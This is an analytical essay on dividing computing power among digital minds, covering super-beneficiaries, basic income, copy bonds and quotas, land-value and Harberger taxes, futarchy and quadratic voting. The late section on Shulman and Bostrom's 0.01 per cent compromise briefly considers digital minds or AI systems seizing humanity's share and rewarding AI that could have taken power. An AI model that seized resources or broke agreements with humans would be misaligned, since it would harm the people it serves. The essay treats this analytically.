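A right to keep running does little for a mind that can't pay for hardware. If a society guarantees that right to every mind, somebody has to supply the computing power, and the society has to decide how much each mind should get. The obvious answer, an equal share for each mind, works badly when minds can copy themselves or gain very different amounts from the same share.

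### Three standards for a fair share

Suppose a council has 30 units of computing power to give to three minds. L is an old emulation that gets 1 point of well-being from each unit. M is a newer emulation that gets 2 points, and N, whose makers designed it to enjoy life, gets 6. The council could give each mind the same number of units, divide the units so that all three are equally well off, or give each unit to the mind that gains most from it.

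The council could also auction the units. If L has 60 credits, M has 24 and N has 6, and each spends everything on hardware, the price settles at 3 credits per unit.

| Mind | Well-being per unit | Equal units | Equal benefit | Most benefit per unit | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| M | 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| N | 6 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Total well-being | | 90 | 54 | 180 | 48 |

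The auction meets none of the three standards, and here it produces the least well-being. A bid shows what a mind would give up for a unit. If a unit adds b points to a mind's well-being and one more credit would add m points, the mind will pay at most b/m credits. Suppose a credit is worth 0.1 points to a rich mind and 2 points to a poor one. The rich mind will pay up to 10 credits for a unit that brings it 1 point, while the poor mind will pay at most 3 credits for a unit that brings it 6 points. Bids therefore rank minds by benefit only when a credit is worth the same to all of them. Equal budgets would turn this auction into an equal division, though they can do more than divide goods equally when minds trade several different goods.

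Defenders of the auction can reply that no council knows how many points a mind gets from a unit. A mind's choices do not reveal this because, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, multiplying all of its utility scores by ten changes none of its choices. The scores therefore cannot show that it wants something more strongly than another mind does. One remedy is to rescale everyone's scores so that each mind has equal influence, but this could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and it ignores the emotional force behind a desire. Another remedy is to weight minds by their bargaining power, which Shulman and Bostrom consider dangerously close to "might makes right".

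If the council has to ask minds how much they benefit, they can cheat in different ways under each standard. Under equal benefit, N could claim to get only 1 point from each unit. It would then receive 12 units instead of 3, and its real well-being would rise from 18 points to 72. If units went to whoever benefits most from each one, L could claim to get 7 points per unit and take everything. Equal units require the council only to count minds, but a mind could get extra shares by copying itself.

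### Super-beneficiaries

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also describes a hypothetical "utility monster" that gains more well-being from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, would apparently require sacrificing everyone to it. N is a mild example, since giving it all 30 units produces twice as much well-being as dividing them equally.

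Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they describe several ways for digital minds to qualify. They prefer this term to "utility monster" because "monster" is an offensive name for someone who merely has great needs or an extraordinarily good life.

Digital minds could be very numerous. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but not hard to imagine a population millions of times larger. Each digital mind might also need less energy than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many years of life.

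Speed also matters, because a rich digital mind can keep buying subjective years by running faster. Those years benefit a mind that already exists, so even people who see no value in creating new minds have reason to count them.

Digital minds might also have more intense experiences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made human pain stronger than human pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few seconds in a fire, while no meal or sexual encounter can improve those chances as much in so little time. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could create minds that want very little, such as for someone to press a certain red button once.

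The size of minds could matter too. If well-being grows more slowly than the computing power a mind needs, a society gets the most well-being from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mathers objects that population size does not belong on this list, because a large population may produce more well-being than a small one without any member getting more from a unit of resources. He is right about the definition, but a million ordinary minds can exhaust a budget as easily as one extraordinary mind, so the distinction makes little difference to a government that has to support everybody.

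Mathers's other doubts are more damaging. Shulman and Bostrom cite no evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than humans. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and achievement. Mathers also suspects that the most intense pleasure possible is equally strong for all conscious minds. A commenter replied that one could start with two identical brains and change one step by step, for example by making its pain-causing neurons less sensitive. This might show which brain suffers more but not how much more, which a council would need to know to weigh one large gain against ten smaller ones.

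If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Most other moral views let people keep at least some of what they own. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these views still face a problem, because an ordinary commitment such as paying benefits without discrimination would direct resources towards minds that are numerous and need few resources to support.

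### A basic income in hardware

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, regardless of what they own or earn. In the three-clan economy, the government could provide one in hardware. It might divide all 1,200 units equally, or only the 297 units that a 45 per cent tax raises after waste.

| Number of minds | Share of all 1,200 units | Share of the 297-unit fund |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
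| 297 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

With 112 minds, each payment from the fund covers its recipient's running cost and leaves 1.7 units over. A new copy can therefore live on its payment without working, and its clan gains the surplus. Copying remains worthwhile until there are 297 minds, when each payment exactly equals the running cost. Beyond that, minds with no other income have to run below human speed.

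A higher tax would hardly help. In this example, a tax at rate t gives the fund t − t² of all the hardware after waste. That share is largest at a rate of 50 per cent, when the fund would get a quarter of the hardware. This is only 300 units, enough to support three more minds.

The speed of copying makes this problem urgent. The population would take nearly a century to rise from 112 to 297 if it grew by 1 per cent a year, but only about six weeks if it doubled every month. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, not just in the very long run.

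If humans drew on the same fund, they would be the first to suffer. Suppose the fund could support either 1,000 humans or, on the energy figures above, 120,000 digital minds. With equal payments, humans could no longer live on theirs once there were more than 1,000 recipients. At that point a digital mind would still receive almost 120 times its running cost, so copying could continue until the payment was less than a hundredth of what a human needs.

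The government could vary the payments instead. Shulman and Bostrom describe a stipend, rationed by what they call equal benefits, that would give a digital mind a year of life rather than give a human a day. This rule maximizes the benefit per unit. If the aim were to leave everyone equally well off, humans would receive the larger payments. Mathers thinks that would be fair, because many countries pay disabled citizens benefits that others cannot claim, and few people regard this as discrimination. His comparison justifies paying humans 120 times as much, but if 1,000 humans already needed the whole fund, nothing would be left for even one digital mind.

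Another option is to stop copies from creating new claims. The fund could give each clan 99 units, regardless of its size. A clan would then gain nothing by copying, but each member of clan A would get 49.5 units while each member of clan C would get 0.99, slightly less than it needs to run. Alternatively, the government could give the 112 existing minds one claim each and make copies share their original's claim. Each claim would be worth 2.7 units, so an original that made nine copies would leave all ten with 0.27 each. The fund would not run out, but it would no longer guarantee every mind enough to run.

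### Bonds, quotas and the freedom to reproduce

A guaranteed minimum for every mind requires some control over how many minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest bonds and quotas, and these two methods would distribute the right to reproduce very differently.

Suppose the law required anyone who made a copy to give it one unit outright. Clan A could make up to 798 copies and clan B up to 290, but clan C could make none, because its members own only the units they run on. A bond in money instead of a unit would be less secure, because the rent could rise. At 5 per cent interest, a bond of 40 credits would cover a rent of 2 credits a year, but at a rent of 3 the copy would be a third short. Either kind of bond would protect the fund only if copies with bonds could not also claim the basic income.

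A quota would limit the population directly. To guarantee everyone 2 units from the fund, the government could let the population grow to at most 148, so it could issue only 36 permits to make copies. If it auctioned the permits, clan A could buy them all. If it held a lottery with equal chances for every mind, clan C would win about 32, but its winners would need to find hardware for their copies until the first payment arrived.

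Both rules conflict with reproductive liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have children. Some reasons for protecting this freedom among humans concern the body, since a government can enforce birth limits only by interfering with pregnancy or punishing people for it. A limit on copying would require neither. Other reasons apply at least as strongly to digital minds. A government that decides who may reproduce can favour its supporters, and do so much faster if the new citizens are adults within minutes. Having descendants may also matter as much to a digital mind as having children does to a human.

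A bond interferes less than a quota because it lets anyone reproduce who can provide for their offspring. Human parents also have a duty to support their children, but the law does not usually make them prove in advance that they can afford to. A society that did would reserve parenthood for the rich. Bonds would be fairer if poor minds could meet them with loans or insurance. But if competition pushed wages down to the cost of running a mind, a copy would have nothing left to repay a loan.

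In a 2006 email debate, Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about whether limits on creating minds would wrong the minds that were never created. Hughes argued that reproductive rights have to be balanced against other rights, and that people who might exist have no rights. Hanson thought possible people should count. He was grateful to those who had created him, and considered it a good deed to create anyone whose life would be worth living. In his view, any policy that greatly raises uploads' wages would prevent vast numbers of them from existing, which is a serious objection to it, though not necessarily a decisive one.

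Hughes pointed out that this reasoning seems to lead to the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Hanson answered that it had never seemed repugnant to him. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to oppose quotas, even when a basic income depends on them. People who find the conclusion repugnant can accept quotas more easily, but they still have to justify letting existing minds reserve the hardware for themselves.

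Hanson illustrated his doubts about enforcement with an example in which an upload costs 1 dollar a year to run and the law sets a minimum wage of 100 dollars a year. An upload who needs 10,000 employees can pay them a million dollars a year, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself, who will not complain, for 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the machines. To catch him, the authorities would have to inspect every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson could not imagine regulation raising uploads' wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. Hughes agreed that enforcement would have to be global, but expected technology to make it cheaper.

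### Taxing copies instead of forbidding them

In a 1994 article, Hanson proposed that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads and copies, rather than delay or segregate them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. But he noted that if every copy counts as a person, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Most of the recipients would be humans whose labour had lost its value but whose incomes were still far higher than an upload's.

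Who bears a tax on copies depends on the supply of hardware. In the earlier example where copies filled every spare unit, clan C's 1,088 new copies each earned 2 credits a year and paid 2 in rent. Suppose the government charges each of them half a credit. Rent already takes all their income, so the most they can offer for a unit falls to 1.5 credits. The owners still accept, because using the unit for their own speed is worth only 1 credit to them. The tax raises 544 credits, and the owners bear all of it through lower rents, with clan A losing 399 and clan B losing 145.

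The result changes if factories supply any amount of hardware at a rent of 1 credit. The rent cannot fall further, so fewer copies exist and wages settle at 1.5 credits instead of 1. Customers pay more for the work, and the remaining copies still keep nothing. Hanson's remark also holds for uploads who own the hardware they run on. If the half-credit tax covered clan C's 100 original members, each would lose a quarter of its 2-credit income.

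Hughes had criticised the article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". He favoured a basic income and thought Hanson regarded redistribution as a grudging concession to political unrest. Hanson answered that economists usually start with what would happen under little regulation, so he had described that case. He said he did not oppose redistribution, but wanted to know who would pay and who would receive.

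Deciding who is poorest is hard when minds can copy themselves. Hanson observed that if we count possible people, the poorest are the uploads that a government prevents from existing. Among existing minds, the poorest are copies who value life even when it is hard, yet their clans are the richest if wealth means having many copies. Humans have much larger incomes than uploads, but many would have less relative to what they need to survive. A few humans might earn high wages for rare abilities while owning nothing else.

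When Hanson asked which of these groups Hughes wanted to help, Hughes replied that money should go from rich to poor, regardless of their number or what they were made of. Hanson thought this left the question "Equal in what?" unanswered. A tax law does need an answer, but Hughes could object to extreme inequality without settling every hard case. In the example with full copying, clan C has 1,188 members and an income after rent of 200 credits, while clan A's two members receive 1,600, so clan C is richer only if its members count as its wealth.

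Hughes eventually conceded that deciding whether to treat a clan of copies as one very rich individual or as countless very poor ones was a serious problem. He wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately because they would soon diverge. He also thought humans' higher living costs deserved less weight if those humans could become uploads but refused. Hughes drew the same conclusion about people who refuse a cure for a disability, but he warned against portraying everybody who stays biological as undeserving. A human could reasonably refuse uploading if the scan destroyed the brain and they doubted that the upload would be the same person.

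### A tiny share of an enormous total

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would give super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

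If both estimates are right, each side has good reason to agree to the compromise before it knows who will control the resources. With an even chance of getting everything or nothing, each would expect only half of its best outcome. Gambling would be better for humans only if their chance of winning were above 90 per cent, and for supporters of the super-beneficiaries only if theirs were above 99.99 per cent, and these cannot both be true. People unsure which moral theory is correct could also accept the compromise to limit the harm if they are wrong.

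Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the figure of 90 per cent. He supposes they mean that extra resources matter less the richer someone already is. Whether that is enough to justify the figure depends on how quickly the benefit levels off. If every tenfold increase above subsistence adds the same amount to human well-being, losing 99.99 per cent of resources removes four of those increases. Humans would then keep 90 per cent of the benefit only if having everything would have given them 40 tenfold increases. The world would need 10^40 times the resources required for human subsistence.

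The compromise is much easier to achieve if well-being has a ceiling. Suppose humans with resources R reach R/(R + k) of their highest possible well-being, where k is the amount that gets them halfway. They then need 9k to reach 90 per cent, so a 0.01 per cent share is enough if total resources are 90,000k. Neither formula has special authority, and the totals they require differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Mathers adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that advanced technology might give humans new ways to live better that need a lot of resources, in which case their well-being might not level off so soon. In an economy no larger than that of the three clans, 0.01 per cent would be 0.12 units, enough to run one mind at about an eighth of human speed.

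Bostrom and Shulman later listed several minimum shares for humanity, which they thought plausible but progressively harder to defend. They proposed that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, then that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and finally that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent, well below humanity's share under the compromise, while 10 per cent is a thousand times that share.

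The agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because humans could bargain by refusing to create super-beneficiaries but would lose that power once they had created them. If super-beneficiaries acted together, taking the humans' 0.01 per cent would gain them so little that even a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing everything should deter them. A small group might decide differently, because if a million equally rich factions shared the other 99.99 per cent, the human share would be worth about 100 times what any one of them owned.

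Moral arguments might not restrain them either. A utilitarian who accepted the compromise to avoid losing everything would no longer have that reason to honour it after winning, since each remaining unit would still produce more well-being elsewhere. The philosopher Nicholas Agar cited a similar danger in arguing against creating beings with stronger moral claims than humans. Shulman and Bostrom answer that people already accept the expense of protecting minorities such as the elderly, disabled people and white rhinos. A majority can therefore value a costly minority, but those who pay for these protections are mostly human and often expect to be old themselves. Super-beneficiaries would not expect this, so Shulman and Bostrom consider designing them to support the arrangement.

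*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the bargain does not require super-beneficiaries. An AI system that wanted only to make paperclips should be nearly as satisfied with 99.99 per cent of the universe as with all of it, and humans would still get more than they could imagine. But nobody knows how to make such a deal and be sure the other side will keep it. If this is right, the compromise is a bargain between powerful parties and provides no evidence that the larger share is fair.

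The post also criticises Bostrom and Shulman for treating AI systems too much like humans. It imagines an election campaign that trains AI systems to post propaganda, which they keep doing after their candidate loses. Silencing them might hurt them more than it would a human, because their training may have made posting as vital to them as breathing is to us. The post argues that freedom of speech is the wrong way to think about this case, because the mistake was creating minds that wanted something nobody else wanted. The same mistake could undermine all three standards for a fair share, since a council could accurately estimate how much each propaganda system gained from a unit of computing power and still have no good reason to supply it.

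One of the two writers replied that the propositions were the "wreckage of an abandoned book project", intended to cover a wide range of scenarios. He thought reasoning from human analogies was unreliable here, but reasoning from first principles might be even worse. The critic did support one of the paper's suggestions, to store early AI systems so that people could revive and compensate them later. It seemed fair to reward minds that could have taken power and chose not to, but the critic wondered whether it was naive to expect a more powerful AI system to treat humans the same way.

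## Arrangements that combine voting with trade

A society that guarantees every mind some hardware must still divide the rest, which it can do partly by vote and partly by trade. It might give all minds equal budgets and let them bid, or own the hardware in common and rent it out. It might vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies, sell votes at a price that rises with each one a mind buys, or let minds move to the government they prefer. The designers of these arrangements mostly had humans in mind and seldom asked what a participant could gain by copying itself.

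### Equal budgets

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an uninhabited island. Each receives the same number of clamshells, and they bid for everything on the island until supply equals demand. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if nobody prefers someone else's goods to their own. It does pass, because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it. Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

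If all hardware is alike, equal budgets just buy equal shares. But suppose 480 of the three clans' 1,200 units are near their customers and 720 are in remote data centres. Of the 112 minds, 64 members of clan C talk to customers all day and want only nearby units. The other 48, including everyone in clans A and B, run long calculations and want only remote ones. Dividing each kind equally would give every mind 4.3 nearby units and 6.4 remote ones, so every mind would have hardware it had no use for.

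If each mind gets 75 credits instead, the minds that want nearby hardware have 4,800 credits to spend on 480 units, and the price settles at 10 credits a unit. The others have 3,600 credits for 720 units, and their price settles at 5. Minds that serve customers get 7.5 nearby units each, minds that calculate get 15 remote ones, and nobody wants to swap. Clan A's two members do much worse than before, so the arrangement suits hardware that is public or has no owner yet, like Dworkin's island. Voters would decide which hardware to auction and how often to renew the budgets.

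Equal budgets can fail when goods come in large pieces. If two students have 100 points each and both want the last seat in a course, no price lets only one of them afford it. The economist Eric Budish showed in 2011 that a school can nearly solve this by making the budgets slightly unequal and tolerating a few surplus or missing seats. If there are M courses, each student takes at most k, and 2k is no larger than M, the total mismatch need not exceed √(2kM)/2, measured by squaring each course's mismatch, adding the squares and taking the square root. For 50 courses and five per student, that is about 11 seats, however many students there are. A student may still envy another's timetable, but removing a single course from it would end the envy.

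Budish and colleagues built a system on this principle for the Wharton business school, which has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a term. Students reported being more satisfied with it than with the auction it replaced, and thought its results were fairer. Hardware is easier to divide than course seats because a mind can run on half a unit. But the school knew exactly how many students it had, while whoever allocates computing power may not know how many minds there are.

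In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply Dworkin's auction to AI agents that act for human users. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, and the agents would bid for computing power, datasets and priority in the queue. The equal budgets are meant to offset differences between the agents, since more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent could still bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

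Their proposal gives the money to users, so a user who runs a thousand copies of an agent has no more to spend than a user who runs one. This protection against copying disappears if the agents are digital minds with claims of their own and each receives a budget. Suppose the budgets renew every month and all units are alike. Clan A's two members can buy about 21 units and run 21 minds on them. At the next renewal, those minds hold 21 of the 131 budgets and can buy 192 units. If they run copies on all of these, clan A holds 192 of 302 budgets a month later and can buy 763 units. To prevent this, copies would have to share their original's budget.

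### Common ownership with private use

A society could instead own all the hardware in common and rent it to the highest bidders. It could achieve almost the same effect without seizing any machines by taxing each one at its full rental value, because the nominal owner would then pay as much as a tenant would. The American writer Henry George proposed such a tax on land in 1879, arguing that nobody had made the land and that taxing it would not make it disappear.

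Suppose a unit rents for 1 credit a year, and the government collects all the rent and shares it equally among the 112 minds.

| Clan | Units per mind | Tax per mind | Payment received | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 10.7 | −389.3 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 10.7 | −19.3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10.7 | +9.7 |

While the stock of hardware is fixed, this tax need not cause any waste, because an owner who leaves a machine idle still pays it. But hardware, unlike land, has to be manufactured. If a machine costs 10 credits and rents for 1 credit a year, its builder earns 10 per cent a year before tax and nothing after it, so building stops. George's argument applies better to the sites and energy sources that data centres depend on. A government that also wanted to tax the machines could let builders keep the rent for some years first.

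Pittsburgh comes closest to a test on land. From 1979 it taxed land at more than five times the rate on buildings. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that the value of the city's building permits was about 70 per cent higher in the 1980s than in the previous two decades, while permits fell in most comparable cities. They attributed much of the increase to a shortage of offices, and thought the tax had helped mainly by letting the city avoid other taxes that would have discouraged building.

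Equal payments would reward copying, as a basic income in hardware does. Raising the rent would not discourage copying, because each mind's payment would rise with it and still cover the rent on an average share. The government could avoid this by dividing the revenue among clans, or by spending it on things that don't depend on the number of minds, such as power lines.

Officials also have to know what a unit would rent for. The economist Arnold Harberger suggested in the 1960s that owners should declare the value of their property, pay tax on that value and sell to anyone who offered that price. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl extended the idea to most kinds of property in their book *Radical Markets* (2018), with a tax of roughly 7 per cent a year.

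Let v be what a unit is worth to its owner, p the declared price, t the tax rate, and q(p) the chance that somebody buys the unit at that price within the year. The owner expects

q(p) × p + (1 − q(p)) × v − t × p

A slightly higher price brings in more if the unit sells, but it makes a sale less likely and increases the tax. At the honest price, p = v, losing a sale leaves the owner no worse off, so only the extra income and the extra tax matter. These balance when the tax rate t equals q(v), the chance of a sale at the honest price, so under that tax rate the owner does best by setting the honest price.

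If a unit is worth 12 credits to its owner, and the best buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20, there is a 40 per cent chance that the buyer values it more than the owner does. The owner declares a value of 12 with a 40 per cent tax, 15.3 with a 7 per cent tax, and 16 with no tax. Posner and Weyl accept some overstatement because a tax high enough to prevent it would discourage owners from improving their property.

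If every unit has a declared price of 10, clan A pays 560 credits a year at 7 per cent and each member of clan C pays 0.7. Anyone may then pay that price for the machine a mind is running on. This is less alarming for a digital mind than it would be for a human homeowner, because a digital mind is easier to move and every other unit is also for sale. The danger is that somebody might buy everything at once. Clan A could buy the other 400 units for 4,000 credits and declare them at 1,000 each, so that nobody could afford to buy them back. The tax on them would be 28,000 credits a year, which would probably ruin clan A, but the other 110 minds would have stopped running long before the tax was due. A member of clan C could protect its own unit by declaring it at 1,000, but the tax would be 70 credits a year and its income is only 12. A better rule would forbid a buyer to switch off a machine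 until the mind on it was running on an equivalent one.

In the twentieth century, Taiwan taxed land at values its owners declared and gave the government the right to buy at those prices. The government seldom did so, and owners commonly declared low values. Under Posner and Weyl's version, anyone could buy at the declared price, so declaring a low value would be riskier. The tax depends on declared values, so clans cannot reduce it by splitting or merging. Paying every mind an equal share of the revenue would still reward copying, because each copy would receive a share.

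### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that voters should say what they want and speculators should work out how to get it. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and later oversee its calculation. For each proposal, speculators bet in one market on what welfare will be if the proposal passes, and in another on what welfare will be if it fails. If the prices clearly show that welfare would be higher with the proposal, it becomes law. The organisers then cancel and refund the bets whose condition was not met.

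Hanson thinks many countries are poor because they adopted policies that informed people already knew were bad. Betting gives informed people a reason to speak up and costs uninformed people money. As evidence that markets gather information well, he cites racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. His longer paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), considers 33 design issues.

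Hanson's scheme would be useful in the three-clan economy because nobody there knows how much hardware taxation wastes. Suppose the goal is to maximise the hardware that the median mind ends up with. Clan C believes that the waste is relatively low, with a = 1 in the earlier formula, and wants a 91 per cent tax. If a is actually 2, that tax wastes 82 per cent of all the hardware and leaves each member of clan C with one unit, the same as before. A 45 per cent tax would have left each with 3.2 units. A trader who knew the true value of a could profit by betting against the higher tax, but would have only one vote in 112 in an election.

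Clan C would still choose the goal. If the goal were the total hardware left after waste, traders would reject both taxes. If it were the rent per unit, they would approve unlimited copying, which raised the rent in the earlier example but left most of clan C's original members much poorer.

Copying gives a clan no extra influence over the prices, because a hundred copies have only the money their clan already had. A rich clan might still bet at a loss to push through a policy it wanted. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can improve a market's accuracy, since informed traders earn more by betting against them. But the informed traders need enough money to do this, and they may not have it when clan A owns two thirds of the hardware.

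*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points out that even if all traders were honest and rational, prices would show how welfare correlates with a policy's approval, which can differ from the policy's effect. Suppose the clans are equally likely to have a good year, with welfare at 0.8, or a bad one, with welfare at 0.4. A festival would reduce welfare by 0.05, but everyone expects it to be approved only in a good year. Bets on welfare with the festival then trade at 0.75 and bets on welfare without it at 0.4, so the festival appears to raise welfare by 0.35. One remedy is to decide some proposals at random and settle only the bets on those, but the society would then have to carry out a few policies that it expected to be bad.

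### Merkle's version and the problem of who counts

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle wants to replace elected representatives in choosing the goal. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, asks every citizen once a year to rate the past year from 0 to 1. The average is that year's collective welfare. Traders bet on a weighted sum of this year's average and all later ones:

D(this year) = 0.05 × (this year's average) + 0.95 × D(next year)

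This looks ahead about 20 years. A bill passes if the price of D is higher with the bill than without it for a whole week. For a mind that runs at 400 times human speed, 20 years is 8,000 subjective years, and the annual poll comes once every 400 subjective years.

In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson objects that citizens would not give honest ratings. A citizen who reports 0.6 has less influence than one who reports 0 or 1, so nearly everybody would report one of the extremes. In the three-clan example, if all 100 members of clan C promise to report 1 if their tax passes and 0 if it fails, and the other 12 minds promise the reverse, traders will expect an average of 0.89 with the tax and 0.11 without it. The tax passes, as it would under majority rule. Hanson also worries that traders could change the rules and choose the judges, so he would bar them from changing basic voting and procedural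 rules.

Using an average gives a government an incentive to change who is counted. If 112 citizens report an average welfare of 0.5 and the government adds 888 minds designed to report 1, the average rises to 0.94 although nobody's life has improved. To guard against this, Merkle proposes admitting newcomers only if traders expect their admission to raise the welfare of existing members. Under this rule, clan C would make up 89 per cent of the minds whose welfare decided whether clan A's copies could join.

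Merkle also considers letting a citizen adopt a newcomer by giving up half of their weight in the average. Copying would then not bias the measure. He acknowledges that this arrangement is hard to reconcile with equal citizenship, but asks how anyone could object if the citizen agrees and traders expect everyone to benefit.

Merkle lets citizens choose in advance the score they will contribute each year after they die. Most would pick something near 0, which gives the government a reason to keep them alive. But a copy made for one day's work might not mind ending and might choose 1, and the government could then raise the average by ending it. The rule also doesn't specify how to count a stored mind. Merkle himself fears a government that stimulates its citizens' pleasure centres so that they always report 1. Digital minds would be more vulnerable to this than humans, because whoever runs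 the hardware could edit them directly.

### Futarchy on blockchains

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have been the main users of futarchy. A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, and its members usually hold tokens that resemble shares. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) published an early argument for governing DAOs by futarchy.

The best-known example is MetaDAO, which hired Hanson as a paid adviser in February 2025, according to CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025). Its traders compare the price of its token if a proposal passes with the price if it fails. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six new projects that raised money through MetaDAO in the last three months of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. Blockworks reports that MetaDAO makes all its decisions through markets, but that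 any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) praises MetaDAO's pricing of proposals but notes that MetaDAO relied on "benevolent dictators" to get things done faster.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this kind of futarchy still needs trusted people to screen proposals for abuse, and that they could favour their own proposals. One commenter thought this danger was more theoretical than practical. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) similarly observes that a few people may decide how a market works even when an ordinary vote approves it. Token holders on the Polkadot network voted this way to fund futarchy. *Treasury Proposal* records that 96.9 per cent of the weighted vote favoured spending about 94,000 of the network's coins on it, though the coins counted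 as support were only 0.69 per cent of the total.

Optimism, which runs a family of linked blockchains, carried out the most informative trial in 2025. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how forecasters and an existing grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants, aiming to increase the money that users deposited with the projects over 84 days. They agreed on two projects. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' five than in the council's, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The forecasters picked the two best performers and also the worst.

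The forecasters' estimates were far too high. One commenter calculated that they had predicted growth of about 239 million dollars, when the actual figure was about 31 million. They used play money, so they lost nothing by exaggerating. The same commenter said the council was a poor comparison because it had seen little more than a list of names, but Optimism replied that the council had been free to gather more information. A writer in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* objected that deposits were a bad measure of whether a grant had worked. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also distinguishes picking projects that will grow from causing them to grow. The trial is weak evidence that forecasters choose better than a committee, because only three of each side's choices differed.

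Optimism's forecasting trial is better evidence about copying. It gave each newcomer 50 play tokens for signing up. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, so about nine in ten accounts were probably fake. People who bet their own money gain nothing by opening more accounts, but giving each participant free betting money rewards copying, as giving each mind a budget would.

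### Buying votes at a rising price

Posner and Weyl also recommend quadratic voting, in which a voter pays n² credits for n votes on a question. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Suppose an outcome is worth v credits to a voter and each vote raises the chance of getting it by s. The nth vote costs about 2n credits, so the voter stops buying when 2n = sv, or n = sv/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, and the option with the greater total value wins. The organisers usually share the credits they collect equally among the voters.

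The 45 per cent tax on hardware would take about 179 units from each member of clan A and 11 from each member of clan B, and give 2.2 to each member of clan C. If all minds value a unit equally and vote only in their own interest, they buy votes in proportion to these amounts. The tax then fails, with 466 votes against it (357 from clan A and 109 from clan B) for every 220 in favour. This is the right result if the aim is to avoid waste, because the tax would have wasted about 246 units of hardware, the difference between the two totals. However, a unit matters more to a mind that has only one, and money prices don't reflect that.

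Now suppose a clan that wants n votes spreads the purchase over k loyal members. Each buys n/k votes, and together they pay

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Under quadratic voting, a hundred votes cost one mind 10,000 credits, but a hundred copies can buy one vote each for a total of 100 credits. The lower price also leads the clan to buy more votes. Suppose a clan of k copies has a total stake of S and buys n votes, and let s be the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. The clan stops buying when the cost of another vote, 2n/k, equals its expected benefit, sS. This gives n = ksS/2, so the clan's votes are proportional to its stake multiplied by its membership.

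| Clan | Total stake in the tax | Relative votes, members voting for themselves | Relative votes, clans voting together | Clans together, after A makes 798 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 357 against | 357 | 715 | 286,000 |
| B | 109 against | 109 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| C | 220 in favour | 220 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The last column assumes the stakes stay the same, although copying would also change who received the tax payments. Loyalty lets clan C win easily without any copying, and copying then gives the vote to clan A. A society could prevent both by charging each clan n² for the n votes its members buy in total. It would have to know which minds belonged to each clan, and groups of unrelated minds could still secretly share their purchases.

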